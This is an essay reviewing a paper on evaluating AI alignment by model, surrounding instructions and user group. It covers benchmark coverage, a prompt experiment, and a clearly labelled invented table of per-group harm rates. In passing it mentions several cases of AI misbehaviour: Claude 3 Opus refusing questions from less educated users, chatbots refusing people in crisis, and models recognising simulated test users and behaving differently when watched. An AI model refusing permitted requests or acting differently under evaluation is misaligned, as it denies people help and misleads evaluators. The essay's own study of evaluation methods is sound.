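They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is everything built around it (such as its instructions, memory and tools) and C is the context, including the users. A test of M alone cannot distinguish between two clinics that use the same model if only one instructs it to ask about current medicines before answering.

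To find out what existing tests cover, two trained coders scored 16 benchmarks, 11 at first and five later, on eight aspects of interaction. They agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. None of the benchmarks scored whether a model helps users check its output, and only one gave any credit for letting users steer how the model works. One coder had wanted to give another benchmark partial credit for covering whether a model helps users check its output, so "none" reflects a strict reading.

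The column most relevant to the user-centred view gets less attention in the paper. Only two of the 16 benchmarks consider who the user is at all, and only CURATe, which tests whether a chatbot remembers safety-critical facts about a person, does so fully. The researchers picked mostly influential benchmarks for the coders to score, so tests with user profiles may be less rare than this count implies. Still, the count suggests that the scores people quote most often leave the user out.

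Vishwarupe and colleagues then tested whether the surroundings matter. They gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under each of four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Coders who didn't know the instructions scored how well each reply helped a user to check it, from 0 to 2. These are the averages for the prompts that left out information the model needed:

| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
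|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State confidence, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Llama scored highest with the plain instructions and Claude with the last set, so the ranking reversed without any change to the models. Each average comes from only 12 transcripts, so the variation in Llama's scores could be chance, but Claude's jump is too large to be explained that way. The jump is unsurprising, since the instructions called for exactly what the coders were scoring. GPT-4o's score didn't move, which is more surprising.

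The experiment varied S and left users out, so it can't show that alignment depends on the user. A high score also doesn't mean that people would check the answers better. In the oversight studies, clearer displays and written explanations often left people's accuracy unchanged and made some people more confident in their mistakes.

The paper's remedy is an "alignment profile" with six entries: the level of the claim, the evidence about the model, the evidence about interaction, the surroundings during testing, the deployment context, and the combinations of model, surroundings and context that the evidence covers. "Not measured" is an acceptable entry. Someone who tested a model with one set of instructions and no users would have to say so beside the headline score.

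However, the paper's rule that evidence from a lower level gives an upper bound for claims at a higher one seems wrong. If it means that a deployed system can't do better than a test of its model suggests, Claude's rise from 0.42 to 2.00 contradicts it. A system's surroundings can make it either safer or more dangerous than its model.

### What a report by user group would contain

An alignment profile asks for the user population in one line. A developer who took the user-centred view seriously would expand that line into a table. This invented one describes harmful replies by a chatbot in simulated conversations:

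| Type of user | Share of users | Conversations tested | Harmful | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of vulnerability | 90% | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.2% to 1.2% |
| Lonely or in money trouble | 9% | 400 | 2% | 1.0% to 3.9% |
| In acute crisis | 1% | 100 | 10% | 5.5% to 17.4% |

The report would begin with the population the shares describe, for example adults who used the product in Britain last month, and the source of the figures. With these shares, the average is 0.73% (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 10). If users in crisis made up 3% and the first group 88%, the average would be 0.92%. Publishing the shares lets a crisis charity replace them with its own.

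The report would give the worst-off group's rate, here 10%, and its interval alongside the average. The interval is wide because the evaluator tested the fewest conversations where the danger was greatest. With a fixed budget, an evaluator should usually run extra conversations for small groups at high risk. The intervals also reflect only random sampling error, not the possibility that the simulated users were unrealistic or the judge was biased, so a careful evaluator would repeat the test with a different simulator and judge and report how much the results changed.

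The reported results should include help as well as harm. A chatbot that refused to talk to anyone in crisis would score zero in the last row, the best possible score. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a test of longer conversations that counts both supportive behaviour and harmful patterns, so such refusals show up in the results.

### Objections to reporting by group

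Evaluators could keep adding user groups indefinitely. Five traits with three levels each make 243 types of user, and testing each type with 100 conversations would take 24,300 conversations. A simulator can produce that many, but the worst result among so many groups will often be a fluke. Suppose a chatbot behaves harmfully in 2% of conversations with every group, and an evaluator tests 20 groups with 100 conversations each. There is about a 65% chance that at least one group will show a rate of 5% or more. To correct for this, evaluators can run new conversations with the worst-scoring group and report only the second result. They can also keep the list short by starting from known causes of harm, such as reassuring people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, instead of from every trait they can name.

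Privacy is a harder objection, because a company has to look for signs of crisis in everyone's conversations to estimate how many users are in crisis. Leaving small groups out of published results protects their members' privacy, but the groups most at risk are often small, so this may also hide how the product affects them. Simulations avoid the privacy problem when estimating r(c, u), but not when estimating w(u). A company could publish a range for the share of vulnerable users instead of a precise figure, since the worst-group rate doesn't depend on that share.

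Invented profiles can also turn groups into stereotypes. A model asked to play a poor or uneducated person may produce a caricature, so a chatbot that does well in the simulation may still do badly with real people from that group. Worse, a developer might use the results to treat everyone in a group as fragile, as when Claude 3 Opus refused questions from less educated users. Expert panels like Elevate's help with realism. It would also help to ask people from each group whether they recognise themselves in the transcripts, and to describe profiles more by situation than by identity (for example, "has stopped sleeping and is about to spend their savings").

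Vishwarupe and colleagues address the complaint that results tied to particular settings can't be compared between companies by suggesting that companies test with the same fixed surroundings. Companies could also test with a shared set of user profiles, adding any other groups their products serve. However, shared profiles make cheating easier. A developer can train a model on the published conversations until it handles those 30 or 50 simulated users perfectly, or can leave out the groups with which it does badly. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that their template makes strategic use of "not measured" easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. An outside body could make cheating harder by keeping some profiles secret and replacing them regularly, though it would still have to decide whom to include. A model that recognised the style of a simulated user could also behave well in the test and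 differently with everybody else.
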